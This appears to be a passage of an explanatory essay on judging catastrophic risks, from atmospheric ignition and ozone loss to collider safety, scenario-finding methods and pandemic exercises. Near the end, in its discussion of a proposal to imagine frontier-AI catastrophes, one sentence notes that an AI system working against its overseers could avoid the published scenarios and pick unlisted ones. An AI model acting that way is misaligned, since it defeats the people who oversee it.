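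The reaction can spread only if newly heated air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. Hot electrons give off X-rays, which carry energy away because air is transparent to them. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the gains with the losses in LA-602, a 1946 report for Los Alamos National Laboratory that stayed secret until 1979. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately overestimated the danger wherever they were unsure. For example, they assumed every fusion released as much energy as the most dangerous of the likely reactions. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, although the margin shrank as the air got hotter.

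Theory can therefore rule out a danger without precise numbers. The three physicists needed only an upper limit on the rate of fusion. But they left open a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and they called for further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

LA-602 came a year after the first nuclear test in July 1945, but according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), Konopinski had already shown that the bomb could not ignite the atmosphere. The weakest part of the report's argument was its assumed fusion rates. In the early 1950s, after the United States had exploded several bombs, physicists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee measured the rates with an accelerator and found them lower than the report had assumed.

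Compton reportedly said in a 1959 interview that he would have stopped the project if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. With 2.3 billion people alive, that limit equals about 7,000 expected deaths. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found nothing in LA-602 that could have produced such a figure. Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. If a calculation shows that energy losses always exceed gains, any probability of disaster has to come from doubts about the calculation.

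### CFCs and the ozone layer

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise damage DNA. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy some of it. CFCs are so stable that they drift up until strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. The chlorine then reacts in two steps:

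Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is not used up in the reaction, so it can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Nobody had observed any loss of ozone, but there was already good evidence that CFCs stay in the air. James Lovelock and colleagues had found in 1971 that almost all the CFCs ever made were still there, according to *The Antarctic ozone hole* (Douglass, Newman and Solomon, 2014).

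According to Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), Rowland and Molina forecast an ozone loss of 7% to 13% over a century, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in aerosol sprays. Later forecasts were mostly lower. In 1982 the US National Academy of Sciences suggested 5% to 9%. By 1984 the usual estimate was 2% to 4%, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). Reason reports that the Academy then thought total ozone might rise by 1%. A minister following these figures could reasonably have concluded that scientists were coming to agree that the problem was small.

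In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that October ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 30%. Nobody had expected so large a loss so soon, or in that place and season. Chemists had thought that most chlorine in the stratosphere was held in harmless compounds. They had not considered reactions on the particles of the thin clouds that form there in the Antarctic winter. These reactions turn the compounds into a form of chlorine that weak spring sunlight can split. The freed chlorine destroys almost all the ozone between 16 and 20 kilometres up by early October.

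The theory had correctly identified CFCs as the hazard but badly underestimated the harm to the ozone layer because the models left out a reaction, much as reactor studies leave out accident paths. In 1987, while scientists were still debating what caused the ozone hole, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs and later ended their production. Douglass and colleagues describe a simulation in which CFC use instead grows by 3% a year, with large ozone losses worldwide by 2060.

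The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that a 2022 assessment projected ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica and 2040 over most of the world. Weather caused more ozone loss in 2026 than in 2025, but the American agency NOAA (2026) considers the recovery still on track.

### Recombinant DNA

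In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and other scientists warned that the altered bacteria might escape, colonise people and spread cancer genes. No one had fallen ill, and no one knew whether such bacteria could survive outside a laboratory.

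Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain kinds of experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, to decide how to proceed. They agreed to match the precautions to the suspected danger. Low-risk experiments could go ahead in ordinary laboratories, riskier ones needed sealed rooms and bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory, and a few should not be done at all. The US National Institutes of Health issued rules along these lines in 1976.

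The rules also gave researchers time to test whether the fear was justified. In one experiment, they put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The government relaxed the rules from the late 1970s, and there is still no known epidemic of the kind people feared. The early safety record was weak evidence that the experiments were harmless, because the precautions might have prevented harm. The decades of work under looser rules are much stronger evidence that most of them were harmless. They are weaker evidence about deliberate attempts to make a dangerous organism, which the Asilomar meeting largely set aside.

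### Nuclear winter

Until the 1980s, most studies of nuclear war focused on blast, heat and radioactive fallout. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that fires would also put huge amounts of smoke into the air. The following year Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan calculated that smoke from burning cities could block so much sunlight that inland temperatures would drop to between −15°C and −25°C within weeks. Crops could then fail even in countries that had not been bombed.

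The 1983 paper "Nuclear Winter: Global Consequences of Multiple Nuclear Explosions" treated the Earth as a single column of air, with no oceans to keep the land warm. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found a much milder cooling, closer to autumn than winter. But in 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues, using a modern climate model, found that sunlight would heat the smoke from burning cities and lift it above the rain that would otherwise wash it out, so a large nuclear war could cool the Earth for a decade.

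The climate part of the theory is now better supported than the estimate of how much smoke there would be. That estimate is the product of four figures: the amount of material in the target areas, the share that burns, the soot each burned tonne gives off, and the share of soot that reaches the stratosphere. If each figure could be off by a factor of two, the estimate could be off by a factor of 16 in either direction. In 2018, scientists at Los Alamos modelled a war between India and Pakistan and found far less soot reaching the stratosphere than Robock's group had assumed.

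Oil and forest fires allow a partial test of nuclear winter theory, which concerns smoke from burning cities. In 1991 Sagan warned that burning oil wells in Kuwait might disrupt the climate across much of Asia, but the smoke stayed low and cleared within weeks once the fires were out. In 2017 smoke from Canadian wildfires rose for two months as the sun heated it, much as the theory predicts. Mikhail Gorbachev said that the research had influenced him, although the superpowers had several other reasons to cut their arsenals.

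### Particle colliders

Colliders smash particles together at nearly the speed of light, and physicists have considered whether this could destroy the Earth. One way it might is by creating strange matter, which contains a type of quark not found in ordinary atoms. Kent lists five conditions for this to happen: strange matter is stable, small lumps of it can carry a negative charge, a collider can make such lumps, the lumps survive being slowed down, and they absorb one atomic nucleus after another until they have converted the whole planet. Physicists generally find the arguments against the first three conditions convincing, but if those three held, the last two would be plausible.

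Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened near New York in 2000, two groups of physicists drew on observations as well as theory to assess the risk of catastrophe. Cosmic rays with similar or greater energy have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. The groups used the Moon's survival and the observed rate of exploding stars to derive upper limits on the risk over the collider's ten-year life. One group's main limit was 2 in 100 million. The other's ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on how cautious its assumptions were.

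The first group put the limit at 2 in 100 million for a ten-year run and wrote that this made the collider safe to run for 500 million years. But if the true risk were at that limit, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point in those 50 million ten-year periods would be about 63%. For a single ten-year run, the expected number of deaths would be 120 in a population of 6 billion. Kent doubts that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. As with the rule of three, the true risk could be anywhere below the limit, including zero.

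The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which started in 2008, raised a similar worry about black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes how the case for its safety kept changing. In 1999, physicists said that no foreseeable collider could make a black hole. In 2001, two teams showed that this one might if space has extra dimensions. CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, then relied on the theory that tiny black holes evaporate at once, until a pioneer of that theory questioned it in 2004. A 2008 paper gave several other reasons to think the collider was safe.

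Johnson also points out that the members of CERN's safety group all worked in its theory division, and that one of CERN's leading theorists later called the reviews a "foregone conclusion". This doesn't show that the collider is dangerous. A correct conclusion may well have several good arguments for it, but people who had decided in advance would also keep finding new ones. The collider has run safely since 2008, but that doesn't rule out danger, because in one scenario a black hole would take 300,000 years to consume the Earth.

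### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what someone should believe after reading a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Their answer was that the report gives only the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

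Here P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose there is 1 chance in 1,000 that the argument is flawed, and 1 chance in 1,000 of catastrophe if it is. The total is

(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

This is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. The same correction would barely have changed a figure of 10%.

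Assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. One of the strange-matter papers reached its conclusion in about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%.

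To help readers judge an argument, they divide it into a theory, a model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. All three have to be good enough for the purpose:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

If the three parts of an argument have a 99.9%, 99% and 99.5% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is flawed is about 1.6%. Lord Kelvin's theory was flawed when he used the Earth's heat to estimate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity supplies extra heat. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a flawed calculation, in which one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

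Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, shows how a model can fail even when the theory is sound. The designers were leading experts who understood the nuclear physics and knew that a mistake could kill people. They expected an explosion equivalent to 4 to 8 million tonnes of TNT, but it reached 15 million. Their model had treated one form of lithium in the bomb as almost inert, but that lithium supplied much of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

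### Objections to the formula

One objection is that both numbers in the second term are guesses. The result depends almost entirely on them, as the table shows for the same one-in-a-billion report.

| Chance the argument is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |

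Ord and colleagues reply that crude guesses are enough to show that nobody should take the one-in-a-billion figure at face value. They also calculate that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the Geneva collider, and its safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They consider it overly bold to assume the chance is that low without a substantive argument.

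There may be such an argument in the strange-matter case. A flaw in a safety report doesn't make the hazard real, and CERN's changing reasons show that a conclusion can stand even when an argument for it fails. If each of the first three strange-matter conditions still had only a 1% chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance of all three would be one in a million, far below 0.15%. But they may not be independent, since a single mistake about nuclear physics could make all three more likely.

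Another objection is that the formula seems to rule out every action. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, and the world is so valuable that even a tiny chance of destroying it seems too great. Ord and colleagues answer that, without a plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's figure is right, the estimate is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

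Independent arguments can shrink the second term but never eliminate it. The 2008 black-hole paper gives three such arguments. Several theories imply that small black holes decay. If they don't, the ones made by cosmic rays should keep their electric charge, which would stop them inside the Earth and the Sun, and both have survived. If that argument also fails, a black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

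Extra arguments for safety add much less protection if they share a weakness, such as a false assumption. Kent warns that the cosmic-ray limits are not fully independent of theory, since physicists need theory to compare natural collisions with artificial ones.

### How often such alarms prove right

The record of past alarms might help us judge how seriously to take a new one. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written by Hansen and Tickner for the European Environment Agency, examined 88 claims that regulators had acted against a danger that was not real. Hansen and Tickner accepted only four, which concerned a 1976 American vaccination campaign against swine flu, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on food irradiation, and extra maize planting against a crop disease. In about a third of the 88 cases the danger was real, and in another third the evidence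 was still unsettled.

They concluded that false alarms are rare. That goes further than their data allow, because they counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and the danger was later judged, with high confidence, not to be real. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism therefore did not count, since no government restricted the vaccine, although many parents refused it. Unsettled cases did not count either. If we include only the four false alarms and the roughly 29 real dangers, about one in eight alarms was false.

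Even that isn't the rate for alarms in general. Most of the 88 came from a few books and articles about overreaction, so the list leaves out warnings that everyone now accepts and those that everyone ignored and forgot. Successful precautions also distort the record, because a danger that regulators prevent can look like one that never existed. Most of the cases concern foods, chemicals and diseases for which there was already some data, so they are an uncertain guide to catastrophes inferred from theory. Of the older cases in this section, only ozone loss has clearly come true, but these are famous cases, not a random sample.

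The swine flu campaign shows that acting on a false alarm can do harm. A soldier in New Jersey died of a new strain resembling the one behind the 1918 pandemic. Experts noted that new strains had always caused major epidemics, and some believed such epidemics came every 11 years. The government set aside $135 million and vaccinated 40 million people, but the epidemic never came, and the campaign led to some deaths. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. Officials thought distribution would then take too long, as it had in 1957. With hindsight the adviser was right, but in a fast pandemic the delay could have killed many people.

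### How likely a danger must be to merit attention

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Emergency rooms already work this way. They examine many people who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because missing a real one is much worse than examining someone unnecessarily.

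Price applies this to artificial intelligence, in response to a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI "doomsday" and concentrate on present harms. He replies that society can do both, and that the burden of proof is heavier for those who dismiss the danger. They have to be extremely confident, and should allow for being wrong, while those who want to investigate it need only show that it is not negligible. He suggests the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about 1 in 10 million, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. Kent derives a far stricter limit from British rules on nuclear waste, which accept at most a one-in-a-million yearly risk of killing about five people. Scaling that up to the whole population gives about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year.

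The standard objection is called Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and threatens to kill a trillion people by magic if you refuse. You think this is almost impossible, but if the threatened number is large enough, the expected loss still seems to favour paying. Price accepts that the objection is reasonable and says that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. He adds that it isn't relevant to AI, where experts give probabilities that are far from tiny. That is a fair reply about AI, but it helps less with colliders, where the probabilities are tiny. The reply about the pencil works better against the mugger, since there is no more reason to think refusing will cause the disaster than paying will.

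A risk can be large enough to justify investigating an activity but too small to justify stopping it. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8 expected deaths. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, removing that risk is worth $80 million, so a $1 million review is worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 80 chance of leading to the risk's removal. The same 8 expected deaths would not justify banning a medical technology that saves thousands of lives.

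### Mirror-image bacteria

Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and all known life uses the same form of each main type. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to build a mirror-image cell, warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe.

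Scientists who warned about mirror bacteria argued that immune systems, and the viruses and other microbes that keep bacteria in check, rely largely on recognising the shapes of molecules. They might therefore fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, which could then infect people, animals and plants and spread with few natural enemies. The scientists thought such an organism was at least a decade away and acknowledged large uncertainties, such as how well it could grow on food that mostly has the wrong handedness.

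Few scientists have defended making mirror bacteria, and the debate in 2025 and 2026 has mainly been about how close research should come to making them. Mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Ting Zhu, a biologist in China who works on these molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 against halting that research over a distant danger. Others would restrict some of the steps between single molecules and a living cell.

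For these hazards, the argument for danger could be flawed, and the same formula applies. If the argument has five steps and each has an even chance of being right, given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is about 3%. That is far above any threshold that Price or Kent would set. There is also a 97% chance that at least one step is wrong, although the organism could still be harmful in some lesser way.

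Mirror bacteria have no equivalent of the cosmic-ray evidence, because as far as anyone knows they have never existed in nature. Researchers also cannot safely make one to test the danger directly, as they did with the tumour virus DNA. Like the physicists at Oak Ridge, they can test parts of the argument, in this case by checking how immune cells respond to mirror molecules that cannot reproduce. Little is lost at present by not pursuing a whole mirror cell, since no one can build one and the drugs can be made without it. The harder decisions concern tools that would make those drugs cheaper but would also make a mirror cell easier to build.

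## Finding scenarios that nobody has listed

On 11 September 2001, members of the terrorist group al-Qaeda hijacked four American airliners, flew two into the World Trade Center and one into the Pentagon, and killed nearly 3,000 people. The official inquiry put imagination first among four kinds of government failure, and "failure of imagination" has been a common explanation for disasters ever since. But the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of its 2004 report, shows that many people had already thought of using aircraft as weapons:

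- In 1998 Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, ran an exercise in which terrorists loaded a business jet with explosives and flew it towards Washington.
- In the same year, intelligence agencies heard that a group of Libyans hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center, but could not confirm it.
- In 1999 analysts at the FAA included a "suicide hijacking operation" in a list of possible al-Qaeda plots.
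- Planners at NORAD, the command that defends North American airspace, considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas would hit the Pentagon.

Each idea stalled for a different reason. The FAA's analysts thought a suicide hijacking unlikely because dead hijackers could not bargain for the release of prisoners. NORAD's planners dropped the Pentagon idea as unrealistic and a distraction from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea. They also assumed a hijacked plane would come from abroad, which would leave time to intercept it. In Clarke's exercise, Pentagon officials said they could launch fighters but had no procedure for getting the president's rules on when to fire. Clarke later said a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one speculative theory among tens of thousands of threat reports.

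Before 9/11, people had already thought of terrorists using aircraft as weapons, so more brainstorming would have helped less than giving someone the job of working out what such a plot would require. After Pearl Harbor, American intelligence had developed a routine of imagining how an enemy might attack, identifying the signs, collecting information on them and preparing defences. The 9/11 Commission found that the CIA's Counterterrorist Center never applied this routine to aircraft. The commission believes that if the center had, analysts would soon have seen that the attackers needed someone able to fly a large jet, and would have looked for flight training as a sign of a plot. In August 2001 the CIA's leaders received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", about a man arrested after behaving suspiciously at a flight school, but it had no effect on warnings.

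The commission admits that it had the benefit of hindsight. Analysts who treated every plot the same way would have had a very long list of signs to watch. But some precautions did not depend on picking the right plot. A stronger cockpit door, for example, helps whether hijackers plan to bargain or to die.

### How people judge an incomplete list

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when a list of causes is incomplete. They showed volunteers a fault tree for a car that won't start, with six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems", and asked them to estimate how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed. The missing causes now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen by the share the first group had given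 to those branches.

| Branch | Full tree | First shortened tree | Second shortened tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | Removed |
| Starting system | 20% | Removed | 36% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | Removed |
| Ignition | 14% | Removed | 34% |
| Other engine problems | 8% | 12% | Removed |
| Vandalism | 5% | Removed | 7% |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 23% |
| Correct share for "all other problems" | 8% | 47% | 61% |

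People who saw the first shortened tree should have added 39 percentage points to "all other problems" but added only 6. The second shortened tree omitted the battery, which the first group thought was the most common cause. Experienced mechanics did better but still added only about half of what they should have. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* likewise found that people who knew more about a subject were more accurate but did not adjust fully.

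Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people overlook causes missing from a fault tree. People may fail to think of the missing causes, may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Such trust would be reasonable in an experiment, but it is dangerous in a risk study, where the reader may be the only check on the list.

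An analyst who adds 10% to a total for "other causes" may therefore be judging only how complete the list looks. The volunteers overlooked causes that most drivers know about, so there is little reason to expect analysts to allow any better for causes that nobody has ever seen.

### Five ways to search

People are bad at noticing what is missing from a list, so engineers and planners have developed routines for adding to it. These routines could be applied, for example, to a waterworks that adds chlorine to a city's drinking water. A pump feeds chlorine solution from a tank into the main pipe, a sensor measures the chlorine further along, and a controller adjusts the pump. Too little chlorine lets germs survive, and too much is poisonous.

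The British chemical company ICI developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the 1960s. A team divides a plant into sections and states what each is meant to do. It then combines a fixed set of guide words with each quantity that matters, such as flow or pressure, to identify possible deviations, and asks what could cause each one and what would follow.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause |
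|---|---|---|
| No | No chlorine enters the water | The tank is empty |
| More | Too much chlorine enters | The controller sticks at its highest setting |
| Reverse | Water flows back into the tank | A valve fails while pressure in the main is high |
| Other than | A different chemical enters | A driver fills the wrong tank |

Something like the last row happened in 1988, when a relief driver emptied 20 tonnes of aluminium sulphate into the wrong tank at a waterworks in Cornwall, England, and contaminated the water supply of about 20,000 people. HAZOP is useful because it makes a team ask questions that seem too silly to raise. However, it examines deviations only one at a time. Ten sections, five quantities and seven guide words give 350 questions, which a team can answer in a few weeks, but there are about 61,000 pairs of deviations.

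System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looks for accidents in which every part works as designed. The analysts name the losses they want to avoid and draw a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback they get. For each command, they ask whether it would be dangerous to omit it, give it, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or too late. Then they ask what could cause each dangerous case. Suppose workers at the waterworks stop the flow for maintenance. Chlorine slowly decays in the still water around the sensor, so the controller correctly detects a low level and keeps pumping in more. When the flow restarts, water with a high concentration of chlorine heads for people's homes. A list of component failures would not include this accident, because nothing has broken.

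In a premortem, a method from the psychologist Gary Klein, the people behind a plan imagine that it has already failed. The manager of the waterworks might tell the staff that a year has passed and thousands of residents are in hospital. Each person spends a few minutes writing down why, and they read out their reasons in turn. Somebody might write that the night shift switched off the chlorine alarm because it kept sounding for no reason. Staff often know such things but don't like to criticise a plan their manager supports. (Banks also search backwards from failure, in reverse stress tests.)

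A red team is a group that plays the attacker, as in a military war game. At the waterworks it might telephone the control room, pretend to be the software supplier and ask for a password. Because red teams try out their attacks, they can measure how often defences fail. In 2015 American officials disclosed that undercover testers had got banned items past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. But the organization still has to fix the weaknesses a red team finds. Bogdan Dzakovic, who led an FAA red team before the September 11 attacks, told the 9/11 Commission that his team had regularly beaten airport security and that the agency had done little about it.

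Scenario planning is for decisions whose results depend on the wider world. Planners separate what is already bound to happen from what is uncertain, combine the main uncertainties into a few different stories, and test the decision against each. If a city is about to rebuild its waterworks to last 40 years, one story might be that the region's only chlorine factory closes during a drought. That would favour a design that can also disinfect water without chlorine.

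The oil company Shell made the method famous. In the early 1970s its planner Pierre Wack asked what the oil-producing countries would want. He saw that several already earned more than they could usefully spend, so they had little reason to keep raising output. In 1972 he presented Shell's directors with a scenario in which oil became scarce and expensive, and the price roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974. Wack wrote that his first scenarios had changed nothing, because they set out the uncertainties without challenging how managers thought the oil market worked.

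### Evidence on the methods

Shell's experience is weak evidence because it is a single company, its own planners told most of the story, and nobody knows how it would have done without them. The evidence for premortems is also weaker than its reputation suggests. Klein wrote in 2007 that imagining an event has already occurred makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. He cited a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, who counted and classified the reasons people gave but did not test whether they were correct. People gave more reasons when they treated an outcome as certain, and whether they imagined it in the past or the future made little difference.

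In 2010 Klein and two colleagues asked 178 students to assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered the students' confidence in the plan more than listing its drawbacks did. Lower confidence is useful if people are overconfident, but it does not show that they found the right flaws. *Problems with Premortems* (2021) confirms that the method reduces overconfidence but finds that people blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck, more than on their own skill or effort. A team that does this may miss the causes it could most easily remove.

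Few studies have compared the engineering methods, and their results are mixed. In one, specialists applied several methods to the same nuclear plant system, and Leveson reports that only STPA found an accident that had happened at such a plant. Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues (2019) used a car's collision-avoidance system to compare STPA with failure mode and effects analysis, which goes through the ways each component can fail. The two methods found almost all the same types of hazard. Each study covered only one system, so neither can show which method is better in general.

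### Estimating what two teams both missed

Two teams that search for scenarios separately can use the overlap between their lists to learn something about what both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose team A lists 40 hazards at the waterworks, team B lists 30, and 20 are on both lists. Team B found half of team A's hazards. If it also found half of all the others, its 30 hazards are half the total, which must be 60. In general,

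total ≈ (A's hazards × B's hazards) / hazards on both lists

The teams found 50 different hazards between them, so about 10 are still missing. If only 6 hazards had been on both lists, the estimate would be 200 in total, with 136 missing, so a small overlap suggests that most hazards have yet to be found.

Nada Shebl and colleagues (2009) had two teams in one hospital analyse how staff used the same two antibiotics. One team found 50 possible failures and the other 58, but only about 16 were on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 180, roughly twice as many as the two teams found between them. This estimate depends heavily on which entries are counted as matches. If ten more pairs described the same failure in different words, it would drop to about 110.

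The formula assumes that the second team is no more likely to find a hazard the first team found than any other hazard. Usually the second team is more likely to find it, because some hazards are obvious to everyone. Suppose there are 100 hazards, and each team finds 80% of the 50 easy ones and 10% of the 50 hard ones. Each team then lists 45, and about 32 or 33 are on both lists. The formula gives a total of 62, so the teams believe they have missed about 5 hazards when they have missed more than 40. If neither team could have thought of the hard ones, the formula's estimate of the number missed would be even lower.

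The estimate is therefore best read as a minimum. Teams with different training share fewer blind spots, but if each team specialises in a different kind of hazard, their lists will overlap too little and the estimate will be too high.

### Pandemic exercises before 2020

Covid-19 allows a test of whether rehearsing a catastrophe leads people to prepare for it. Governments and universities had held several exercises in the preceding years:

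| Exercise | Date | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Alice (UK) | February 2016 | An outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus |
| Cygnus (UK) | October 2016 | A severe influenza pandemic |
| Crimson Contagion (US) | January to August 2019 | Influenza from China, with 586,000 American deaths |
| Event 201 (Johns Hopkins University and partners) | October 2019 | A new coronavirus, with 65 million deaths worldwide |

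The two exercises in 2019 came too late to be a fair test, because nobody can rebuild a stock of masks in a few months. Cygnus took place more than three years before the pandemic. It concluded that Britain's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic and produced 22 detailed lessons. By June 2020 the government had completed work on eight of them, according to evidence given to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. Officials had moved staff from pandemic planning to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal.

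As with September 11, some people had described the danger in writing and others had not acted on it. But British planners had also failed to imagine some of what happened. They concentrated on influenza and on coping with large numbers of deaths, and gave little thought to stopping the spread. The inquiry found that ministers ordered a national lockdown without a prior plan for one. Participants in Exercise Alice had discussed contact tracing and quarantine, but for a much smaller outbreak.

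The best evidence that exercises help comes from South Korea. In December 2019 its disease-control agency rehearsed a scenario in which a family returning from China brought in an unknown coronavirus, and staff later said that this had helped them to introduce tests quickly. However, South Korea had also had a MERS outbreak in 2015 that killed 38 people, after which it changed its laws to allow emergency approval of tests. The outbreak probably helped more than the rehearsal, which is discouraging for anyone preparing for a catastrophe that has no smaller version to learn from.

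### Joining stories to estimates

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a permanent institution for imagining catastrophes from frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems. They divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined but not observed, and those that only God knows. The aim is to keep moving events from the last group into the second, in a repeated cycle:

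1. An agency writes a detailed story of one catastrophe.
2. Underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers, estimate its probability and cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for catastrophes that have really happened.
4. The agency combines all the estimates into a figure for the total known risk.
5. It publishes the story and the new figure.
6. It writes another story.

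Something similar already exists in terrorism insurance. The US Treasury has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive material from a particular street corner in Atlanta. Underwriters can't price "a terrorist attack" in general, so the scenario includes the time of day and the wind direction, which lets them count the insured buildings downwind.

Suppose a catastrophe has an annual probability λ and an average cost ξ. An analyst who doesn't speculate might still notice it, with probability π, so on average this analyst's total is too low by

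(1 − π) × λ × ξ

A catastrophe with a 1 in 200 chance each year and a cost of $40 billion has an expected cost of $200 million a year. If an analyst has a 25% chance of noticing it, their estimate of the expected annual cost will be too low by an average of $150 million.

Carpenter and colleagues accept that the agency's choice of stories may be biased, for example towards dramatic ones, but argue that even biased speculation is better than none. That holds only if the underwriters' estimates are about right on average, which the model assumes. If they put the chance at 1 in 20 instead, the total would be too high by $1.8 billion, a far larger error than the one the exercise was meant to correct. Underwriters learn to price hurricanes by comparing their estimates with later claims, but imagined events produce no claims. The model also requires each catastrophe to have a finite average cost,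 which it does not have if costs follow a power law with an exponent of 1 or less.

The paper raises two further difficulties. Analysts who have worked through many stories may underestimate how much is still unlisted, as the volunteers did with the car. And an AI system working against its overseers could avoid the actions they had published and choose ones they had not thought of. Keeping some stories secret would help prevent this, but fewer people could then check them. Nobody has yet tried the full proposal, and the paper says that trying it is the best way to find out whether it is useless.

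Training the estimators might improve their numbers. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested such training on 71 people who had worked on the national risk assessment of an unnamed European country, and on 118 master's students. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Participants first answered a questionnaire that measured this bias on a scale from 0 to 1, with some questions about national risks such as floods and others about unrelated subjects. They then had about 40 minutes of training, with a short lecture and a group exercise based on the Challenger launch decision, and answered a second questionnaire.

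The analysts showed less bias than the students from the start, even on subjects outside their work, and both groups improved by a similar amount. But the analysts' average score was still above 0.35 after training. Both groups thought they were less biased than the average person, and these beliefs were unrelated to how biased they were.

Half the participants took the two questionnaires in reverse order, but the experiment had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Participants took their second questionnaire straight after the training, and neither questionnaire tested whether they found more scenarios or made better forecasts. Training this cheap may well be worthwhile, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether underwriters could price an imagined catastrophe.

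### Whether vivid stories mislead

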